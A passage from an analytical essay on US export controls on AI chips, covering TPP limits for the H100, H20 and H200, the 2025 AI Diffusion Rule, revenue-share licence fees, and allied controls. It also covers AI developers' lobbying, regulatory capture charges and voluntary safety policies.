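where MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second. Each such operation is one multiplication and one addition, hence the 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Manufacturers usually count both steps already, so in practice one multiplies the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

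Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, the A100's successor. An asterisk marks this as a speed with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut, which is half as high, or 989.5 trillion. The H100's TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, which is 3.3 times the limit of 4,800. Halving the advertised 8-bit speed of 3,958 trillion and multiplying by 8 gives the same TPP.

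The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the revision. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, about one-seventh of the H100's. The table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* gives the same TPP, but the article rounds it to "roughly 2,500", which would have put the chip over a limit. Both chips use an 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon, so the H100's performance density is 19.4 and the H20's is 2.9.

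The upper class of restricted chips covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower class covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. A company could sell lower-class chips to China if it notified BIS and BIS did not object within 25 days. Nvidia's three new products for China fell outside both classes, so the company could sell them without notifying BIS.

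| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Position under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Far above the limit of 4,800 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP is 32 below the 2,400 limit, and density is below 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density is just below 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP is 56 below the 1,600 limit |

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, said that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" and reported that one of the new chips, the H20, ran language models more than 20 percent faster than the banned H100. This is possible because a chip running a finished model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The H20's memory delivers 4.0 terabytes a second, about 19 percent more than the H100's 3.35, and TPP does not take memory into account. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, later urged BIS to block the chip because running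 models had become central to improving them.

In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a product around the limits to give China AI capability, she would restrict its export the next day. Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a licence until 2025.

### The Netherlands and Japan write their own controls

Washington wanted foreign governments to join its restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If only American suppliers stopped selling advanced machines to China, Chinese factories could buy them from ASML and Tokyo Electron. American equipment makers stood to gain if those sales were restricted too, but a security motive explains the request equally well.

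The Netherlands had withheld ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines from China since 2019, after American lobbying. In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that her country would not simply copy the new American measures. The following month ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, argued that the company had already made its sacrifice and that American suppliers had benefited from it. He said China accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's sales but 25 percent or more at its American counterparts. Wennink had an interest in making this argument, but he was bringing the capture charge from inside an allied country and citing sales figures for it.

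The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but published no text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same on 1 September for the more advanced models of ASML's older, deep ultraviolet machines. Neither government named China as the target or adopted a presumption of denial. In 2024 American officials were still urging both to stop their companies from servicing machines already in Chinese factories. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to more than a quarter in 2023, partly because Chinese customers took delivery of earlier orders before the restrictions tightened.

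Washington also gave its allies a reason to write their own rules. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over some older ASML machines containing any American parts, but not where the exporting country controlled the same machines itself. The Netherlands took over the licensing of those machines in September 2024. That month BIS introduced new controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology, with a licence exemption for countries that had adopted equivalent ones. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to a wider range of chipmaking equipment and exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

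An ally could therefore license its own companies' exports or leave the decision to Washington. Under those terms, a government would adopt controls even if it doubted the American case, to keep the decision at home. The Dutch government said it was acting for its own security and may well have believed it, but its adoption of the controls doesn't show whether it did.

### Why no wider agreement followed

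The obvious place for a common rule was the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. In 2022 BIS called its chip control "unilateral" and promised to replace it with any control that a multilateral regime adopted. A year later BIS refused a commenter's request to renumber the new categories as purely American ones, because it planned to submit them to Wassenaar.

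The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have never adopted the chip limits. The arrangement works by consensus and Russia is a member, so after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 Moscow could block any proposal from Washington. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, is not a member. Under its founding document, the arrangement is also not directed against any state or group of states, which is hard to reconcile with a BIS rule aimed at China.

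The 2022 American rule offered China nothing in return for accepting it, since no conduct on China's part would have lifted the presumption of denial. Brazil, by contrast, joined the missile regime because membership let it keep its space rocket and buy parts. Belfield, who elsewhere described the chip controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime, proposes a similar bargain for AI, called a Secure Chips Agreement. Under it, only states that regulated their most powerful AI systems and accepted international safeguards could import advanced chips. China could in principle qualify.

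### Security, sales or supremacy

The controls cost American companies sales, and Nvidia opposed them. In August 2022, when officials first required it to get a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China, the company warned investors that $400 million of sales in one quarter were at risk. In May 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that Chinese companies would build their own chips if they could not buy American ones, and that losing the Chinese market would do enormous damage to the American industry. That November the company said that China and the other restricted countries had been providing 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. That share of the $14.5 billion in data-centre revenue from the quarter that had just ended was roughly $2.9 to $3.6 billion.

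A government trying to win customers for Nvidia is unlikely to have written this rule. But the sacrifice was smaller than those figures suggest, because demand for AI chips exceeded supply and Nvidia could sell elsewhere what it did not sell to China. Its data-centre revenue in that quarter was almost four times that of a year earlier. Most of the loss also fell on Nvidia rather than on the government.

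China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In December 2022 China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to judge national security issues. BIS said in 2023 that the controls "were not implemented as protective trade measures".

The best evidence for the Chinese view came from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who said in September 2022 that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. When a commenter quoted the speech to BIS, the agency answered that the controls were consistent with the policy Sullivan had described. BIS also agreed with another commenter that the $52 billion CHIPS Act, which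 subsidises American semiconductor production, would help maintain American leadership. BIS considered the best policy to be both withholding key technologies from China and promoting those of the United States and its allies.

The controls were a poor way to increase America's share of chip sales, which is different from the lead Sullivan wanted. They pushed Chinese customers towards Chinese suppliers, as BIS conceded might happen. But they were well suited to slowing Chinese AI developers, to the benefit of American ones, and they cut Chinese chip designers off from TSMC. The accusation that Washington used security as cover is only half right, because holding back a rival was the declared aim. The two governments disagree about whether slowing all of China's advanced AI counts as self-defence. American law gives BIS little reason to separate self-defence from holding back a rival, because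 the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 treats leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as a requirement of national security.

Another commenter did challenge the military argument, citing research that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China, which the controls would hardly affect. BIS accepted that this was true of some weapons but replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design need advanced chips. That justifies some control, but it is a narrower reason than the one Sullivan gave.

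### A declaration with nothing for sale

At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, four months after the chip rule, the United States proposed a code for the military use of AI. Governments that endorse the code, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, agree to use military AI in line with international law, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, to test systems throughout their working lives, and to be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. The declaration is not legally binding and doesn't restrict exports, and no company stood to win or lose an order because of it.

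The declaration did not require much of the United States either. It largely matched existing American practice, and the Pentagon had updated its own policy on autonomous weapons the month before the February draft. That draft also included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the State Department left this out of the final version in November. So the declaration, like the one on drones, is weak evidence of American motives.

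The American declaration on military use of AI had 58 endorsements by the end of 2024, slightly more than the 53 for the armed-drone declaration of 2016. Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea endorsed it, as did Israel and France, which had stayed out of the drone declaration. Israel's drone makers had feared that the 2016 declaration would hurt their exports, but they had no such reason to object to the AI declaration, which dealt with military conduct. China, Russia and India endorsed neither declaration.

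At the same summit, China did join the United States in endorsing a separate call to action on military AI, which the Dutch hosts had prepared. That text was vaguer, which made it easier to accept, but it was also not written by the United States.

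## 2025 to early 2026: A worldwide chip licensing plan fails and licences gain a price

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip licensing to the whole world. Companies had until 15 May to comply with the regulation, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. By the end of the year, President Trump was offering to let China buy better chips than Biden had allowed, in return for a share of the revenue.

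### Three groups of countries

In the press release for the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), officials said they wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving trustworthy foreign buyers access. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added a commercial aim, to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

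The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy American AI chips almost without limit: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. China and other countries under an American arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. Everyone else fell into a middle group, which included Poland, Israel, India, Switzerland and Brazil.

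The White House said the 18 had strong protections for technology and that their technology industries were "aligned with" American security and foreign policy interests. BIS published no scores or thresholds for either quality, so a government in the middle group could not easily tell what it lacked.

A company in the middle group could import a small quantity of chips each year without a licence. Above that, BIS would normally approve applications until the buyer's country reached a fixed total for 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse them. A government could double its country's total by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, energy and security. Companies that met strict security conditions could apply for trusted status, which gave them a separate and much larger allowance.

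### From computing power to chips

BIS set these limits in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power it had used since 2023. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so dividing a limit by 15,832 gives the equivalent in H100s. The limits below come from *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the copy of the rule in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalent |
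|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| One middle-group country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | about 49,900 |
| The same country after an agreement with Washington | 1,580,000,000 | about 99,800 |
| One trusted national company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 |
| The same company by 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 319,900 |

These match the White House's round figures of 1,700, 50,000, 100,000 and 320,000 chips. The limit was on computing power, so it would have allowed fewer chips as chips improved. A country buying chips twice as powerful as the H100 would have reached its cap after about 25,000.

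The cap of 50,000 H100s was generous by the standards of early 2025, about 24 times the 2,048 equally fast H800s that DeepSeek had reported using for V3. But it had to cover three years of purchases by a whole country, including its universities, cloud companies and government.

### What a trusted data centre had to promise

A company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could seek "universal" trusted status, which let it build data centres in the middle group without further licences. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and the 18 allies, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its chips in the United States. Companies from the middle group could seek only "national" status, one country at a time, and their government had to have an arrangement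 with Washington.

Both kinds of company needed windowless server rooms and either guards on patrol day and night or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. They had to pass an outside security audit every year and report their chips to BIS twice a year. They could not have ties to the Chinese military, and they needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so. A national applicant also had to list its customers and show that it could prove its chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

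A trusted company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced AI chips or networking equipment from companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. BIS could defend this condition as protection against sabotage or spying, but it also directly affected rival sellers, because it made access to American chips conditional on giving up Chinese ones.

The terms also favoured American cloud companies. The White House estimated that 7 percent of a large company's chips would amount to hundreds of thousands. One American company could therefore have installed more chips in Poland than Poland's whole ordinary allowance, while a Polish competitor would have needed an agreement between governments to grow as large. This looks like Salop and Scheffman's strategy of raising rivals' costs. Yet Microsoft, one of the largest American cloud companies and a likely beneficiary, publicly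 asked the new administration in February 2025 to remove the caps on the middle group.

### The first control on model weights

The rule also created a new class of controlled technology, 4E091, which was BIS's first control on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Exporting such weights would require a licence, and BIS would presume denial for any user headquartered outside the United States and the 18 allies.

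The class covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, except open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models less capable than the best open-weight one. The threshold would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved. If a Chinese company had published a model better than an American company's closed one, the American model's weights would have dropped out of the class. BIS thus avoided a mistake that critics of the drone rules had complained about, the refusal to sell what buyers could get elsewhere.

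The country cap alone would not have stopped a middle-group country from training a controlled model if one buyer held all the chips. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the 50,000 allowed under the cap perform about 4.9 × 10¹⁹. At full speed they would reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. Chips in real training runs work well below full speed, but even at a third of it the run would take about ten weeks. To prevent this, BIS relied on other terms. It forbade trusted companies to train such models in the middle group without permission. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS also set the national companies' allowances about one generation behind what the most advanced models with military uses would need.

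The control placed little burden on American AI developers. Companies with closed models keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet. The rule let them keep selling that access to customers in the middle group.

### Allies and companies object

Seventeen of the 27 members of the European Union were in the middle group: Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and the 13 countries that had joined the EU since 2004, among them Poland and the Baltic states, according to the European Parliament briefing *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Many were NATO allies, whom the United States had promised to defend.

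The Commission protested on the day BIS announced the rule. Its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned that the rule would create "artificial divisions" in the EU's single market and hold back the three countries' AI industries. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association, objected to the unequal treatment of EU members and NATO allies.

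The single-market complaint had merit. The exemption for the 18 allies depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where it put the chips, so a Polish company could not have used it even for a data centre in Germany. Goods move freely inside the EU, which makes it hard to stop chips from leaking through the member with the weakest checks. That is a reason to treat the EU as one destination and agree common checks with it, as the Commission wanted.

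The European governments objected to their own place in the ranking, but none of these statements disputed that China should be kept from buying the chips. Even if few of the governments expected to need 50,000 H100s soon, they had reason to fear the precedent, because the rule gave Washington a say in how fast their computing industries could grow.

American chip companies objected more strongly. Clarke's *Europe joins protests against Bidens’ AI chip sales restrictions* reports that Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach" and that the Semiconductor Industry Association also protested. Anthropic, an AI developer that buys chips and competes with Chinese AI companies, asked the administration in April 2025 to keep the controls and tighten some of them. The companies' positions broadly followed their commercial interests, which doesn't make either side's argument wrong.

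BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It said the rule would have hampered American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The Europeans had made a similar objection. On the same day, BIS warned that using AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei could break American export law anywhere in the world. Washington was removing a limit on its own sellers while discouraging purchases from their main foreign competitor.

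Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the announcement came amid protests from industry and allies, and that companies then could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026. Because the licensing requirements never took effect, the rule is little evidence of what Biden's officials would have done once its drawbacks became visible. It does show that a change of government is a risk for buyers. A country that began negotiating in January to double its allowance would have found by May that the allowance no longer existed.

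### The H20: banned, then taxed

The new administration was at first stricter towards China than its predecessor. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20, which the company had designed to stay just under the 2023 limits. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to Game Industry Library's summary of its accounts (2025). China and the United States were in a tariff war at the time, and a report in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), describes the H20 requirement as a bargaining tool in it.

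In July the administration reversed itself and promised licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. In August Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20 percent of its H20 revenue from China and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down to 15 percent. AMD accepted the same terms for its equivalent chip. Trump described the H20 as obsolete.

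The 15 percent share of sales never amounted to much money. In late August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the coming quarter if geopolitical problems eased, though the company left them out of its forecast (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia also told investors that month that officials expected a share but had published no regulation requiring one. By late October it had sold about $50 million worth of H20s under the licences, and 15 percent of that would be $7.5 million.

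### Can the government charge for an export licence?

Critics in Congress and the legal profession raised two main objections. The US Constitution forbids Congress to lay any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and the president cannot tax without Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licences, also bars the agency from charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

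The government can charge exporters for a service, such as the use of a port, but the Supreme Court interpreted that power narrowly in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998). The court ruled unanimously that a harbour charge of 0.125 percent of a cargo's value was a tax when applied to exports, because the value of a cargo does not indicate how much a ship uses the harbour. By that reasoning, a charge of 15 percent of revenue is even harder to defend as a fee, since processing a licence for a billion dollars of chips does not cost ten times as much as processing one for a hundred million.

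The administration's best answer was that the companies had agreed to pay, so nobody had imposed a tax, but they agreed in order to get a licence that by law must be free. The White House press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics of the arrangement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied that the sales raised a security concern and suggested extending the model to other industries.

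A court was unlikely to settle the question soon. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest right to sue, but they wanted the licences, and without a published regulation they had little to challenge.

### The H200 and a detour through the United States

In December 2025, after a summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive 25 percent. Huang had spent months lobbying for the decision. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters had to show that the sales would not cause a shortage in the United States, ship no more than half as much to China as to American customers, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips.

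The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 6.7 times that of the H20. The new TPP limit of 21,000 was more than four times the 2023 rule's threshold of 4,800 for the most restricted class. Like the 2020 drone speed limit, it allowed the product that the leading manufacturer most wanted to sell but excluded its newest models.

The administration also changed how it would collect the money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips shipped straight from there to China would not pass through American customs. The new arrangement required the chips to enter the United States first, where a 25 percent import tariff applied, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Trump imposed the tariff under a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and he exempted chips for American data centres.

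The tariff was on stronger legal ground because the Constitution bans taxes on exports, not imports. Critics could still call it a disguised export tax, since the chips entered the country only to leave it and the exemptions meant that the tariff fell mainly on those bound for China. The government could reply that the chips stopped in the United States for a separate purpose, laboratory testing. The security claim was stranger, since the tariff law covers threats posed by imports, while the export rules had treated the same chips as a threat because of what China would do with them.

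### What a fee does to a security rule

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said the August arrangement would signal that American security principles "are negotiable for the right fee". The objection is that a chip too dangerous to sell to China does not become safer when the US Treasury gets 15 or 25 percent of the price, whereas if the chip is safe enough to sell, there was no security reason to withhold it and the payment is just a tax.

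That argument goes slightly too far. Some sales may be close calls, in which officials weigh a small military risk against economic benefits, including revenue. Governments accept comparable trade-offs when they sell fighter aircraft. A fee can also discourage a harmful activity without banning it, as a pollution tax does. But a pollution tax is proportional to the damage, while this fee was based on the price of the chips, with no attempt to estimate how much they would add to Chinese military power.

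The larger problem is that taking a share of sales gives the government an incentive to approve them. Under the 2022 rules, most of the cost of refusing a sale fell on Nvidia. Now the government also loses money each time it refuses, so foreign observers have more reason to doubt that an approved chip is harmless. A refusal also becomes better evidence of sincerity, because it costs the government more. An ally that Washington had pressed to restrict its own companies could reasonably ask why it should forgo sales on which Washington was now charging commission. Chatham House argued in April 2026 that the administration's shifts, and its use of chips as a bargaining tool, had made planning harder for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan in particular.

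### The case for selling weaker chips

Lutnick gave the opposite argument in July 2025. He said the United States should keep back its best chips but sell China enough others for Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". Developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, and rewriting it for another company's is expensive. Each sale also takes a customer from Huawei and gives Nvidia money for research. Huang made a similar case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026, calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market.

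On this theory the fee is incidental, and the sale itself serves security by keeping China behind and dependent. A hegemonic arms exporter does the same when it sells weapons to make it hard for buyers to switch suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, support part of this theory, arguing that three years of restrictions narrowed China's gap in AI by forcing it to build cheaper systems of its own. The timing fits, but Chinese companies had strong reasons to catch up anyway, and nobody can observe how far they would have got with unlimited American chips.

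The theory has two weak points. First, it requires the "weaker" chip to stay weak, but within five months the administration went from the H20 to a chip 6.7 times as powerful by the same measure. Second, dependence gives leverage only if the seller might cut off supplies. Washington did that with the H20 in April 2025, which gave buyers a good reason to find another supplier before it happened again.

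### China declines to be dependent

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States promised the H20 licences, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips contained hidden means of tracking them or shutting them down. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, which the lawmakers wanted as a safeguard against smuggling. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, and the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark had offended Chinese leaders.

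China treated the H200 in a similar way. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the aim was to push demand towards Chinese chips, even though the H200 was better than any domestic chip. They infer that China is not racing to build the most capable AI at any cost.

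Beijing seems to have rationed the H200, letting its leading companies have some while protecting the market for Chinese manufacturers. Chinese companies wanted the chips, and several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 during 2026. By early November about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland. That stock was twelve times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland to buy over three years under its ordinary cap.

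In May 2026 Nvidia still assumed no data-centre chip revenue from China in its forecast. In July a senior Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, said that H200 deliveries had begun in very limited numbers. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, a little over 2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. Before the 2023 controls, China and the other restricted countries had provided 20 to 25 percent of data-centre revenue. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government's share of the $2.4 billion was about $600 million.

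On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. The American licences that Huang had spent months lobbying for were still available, and she did not explain why shipments had stopped. Beijing's import limits are one possible reason. Huang had also resigned the week before, in a scandal involving the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China, and the board had just set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

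## 2023–2026: AI companies propose rules for their own products

Nvidia fought the chip rules because they cost it sales. Several companies that train AI models, by contrast, asked governments to regulate their own products. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, was then less than six months old and already the best-known AI product in the world.

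Licences keep out newcomers that cannot afford them, and OpenAI anticipated this objection. Within a week, its leaders proposed an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also said that companies and open-source projects below a capability threshold, which they did not specify, should need no licences or audits.

OpenAI's support for licensing did not last. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to class general-purpose systems such as its own as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill imposing safety duties on the developers of the largest models, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. That was compatible with what Altman had asked for, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before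 releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership. By then OpenAI had strong competitors in the United States and China, and the White House disliked regulation, either of which could explain the change.

In June 2026 OpenAI published a new blueprint that asks for tests for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and a stronger government testing centre. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, observed that the blueprint's apparent list of obligations is a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. A company can easily support such duties, because they bind nobody until the government has built the tests.

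### Who falls above the line

Most later proposals exempt small developers by setting a threshold, commonly 10²⁶ computing operations in training. A training run of that size takes about 28 million chip-hours on H100 chips at full speed, or 84 million at a more realistic one-third of full speed. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the slower run costs roughly $170 million. Few start-ups will ever reach the threshold, but it also exempts any developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing, even if that model is dangerous.

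California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, adds a revenue threshold, so its main duties apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish their safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year (an invented figure). That is 1 percent of revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold and 0.05 percent for one with $10 billion in revenue. Because the cost is fixed, it doesn't change what a rival pays to serve one more customer, so it would have little of the effect on prices that Salop and Scheffman's model of raising rivals' costs predicts. But it could discourage a company from growing past the threshold.

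A closed developer can watch how customers use its model, ban abusers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The publisher of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights, however much money it has. A law requiring any of these measures would burden a closed developer slightly but could end an open developer's business.

### The capture charge against the developers

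The investor Marc Andreessen made this accusation in Yandle's terms in June 2023, calling the heads of AI companies bootleggers who wanted a government-approved cartel protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. In October, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

Their argument could be right even if everyone involved is honest. Open-weight models are a free substitute that limits what closed developers can charge. The closed developers warn of dangers that few outsiders can check, and each warning also advertises how powerful their products are. Lawmakers then ask the same companies for advice, and one clause in the resulting standard can make open-weight models illegal. Andreessen and LeCun had interests too, since Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups and Meta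 was giving away open-weight models.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House's AI adviser, renewed the charge in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that AI was "a real and mysterious creature" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

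According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that SB 53, which the company had endorsed, exempts firms earning less than $500 million, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes support from Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI.

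The revenue exemption is a good answer to concerns about start-ups, but not to the defenders of open weights, who are concerned about large publishers such as Meta and the many small firms that build on their models. But SB 53 did these companies little harm, because it requires disclosure and does not forbid any release. Sacks's 2025 accusation was therefore a better fit for rules that Anthropic might one day support than for SB 53, which it had backed.

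### What researchers and lobbying records show

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences American policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials consider. Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others, which is almost the reverse of Sacks's fear. The interviews identify channels of influence but don't measure how much each has changed policy.

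Lobbying disclosures show how much a company spent and which bills its lobbyists discussed, but not which side they took. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period, and each company spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024.

The fight over SB 1047 allows a better comparison because the companies put their positions in writing. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including removing the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After the legislature weakened the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported it. The governor vetoed it. All these companies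 except Meta had by then published calls for some regulation of AI, so their general statements would have been a poor guide to their positions on a particular law. Amodei later admitted to "mixed feelings" about the bill in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

The division is clearer in election spending. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports such laws.

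### Promises the companies made to themselves

Meanwhile, AI developers had been writing their own safety rules. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. No federal law required these policies. Amodei made that point in June 2025 when he argued against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

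A voluntary policy can delay a company's own products and take up its staff's time, but it imposes nothing on competitors. That makes it a better signal of the company's intentions than a call for legislation, provided the company keeps to it when the burden grows. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google said its own measures would do much less good if others did not adopt them.

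In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its revised policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and adds regular public risk reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead, the same argument the US government had made for selling drones.

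After Anthropic amended its core safety principle, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was discarding a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). A news report carried by ArcaMax compared the change with OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement in 2024, and attributed such retreats to pressure to make money and beat rivals.

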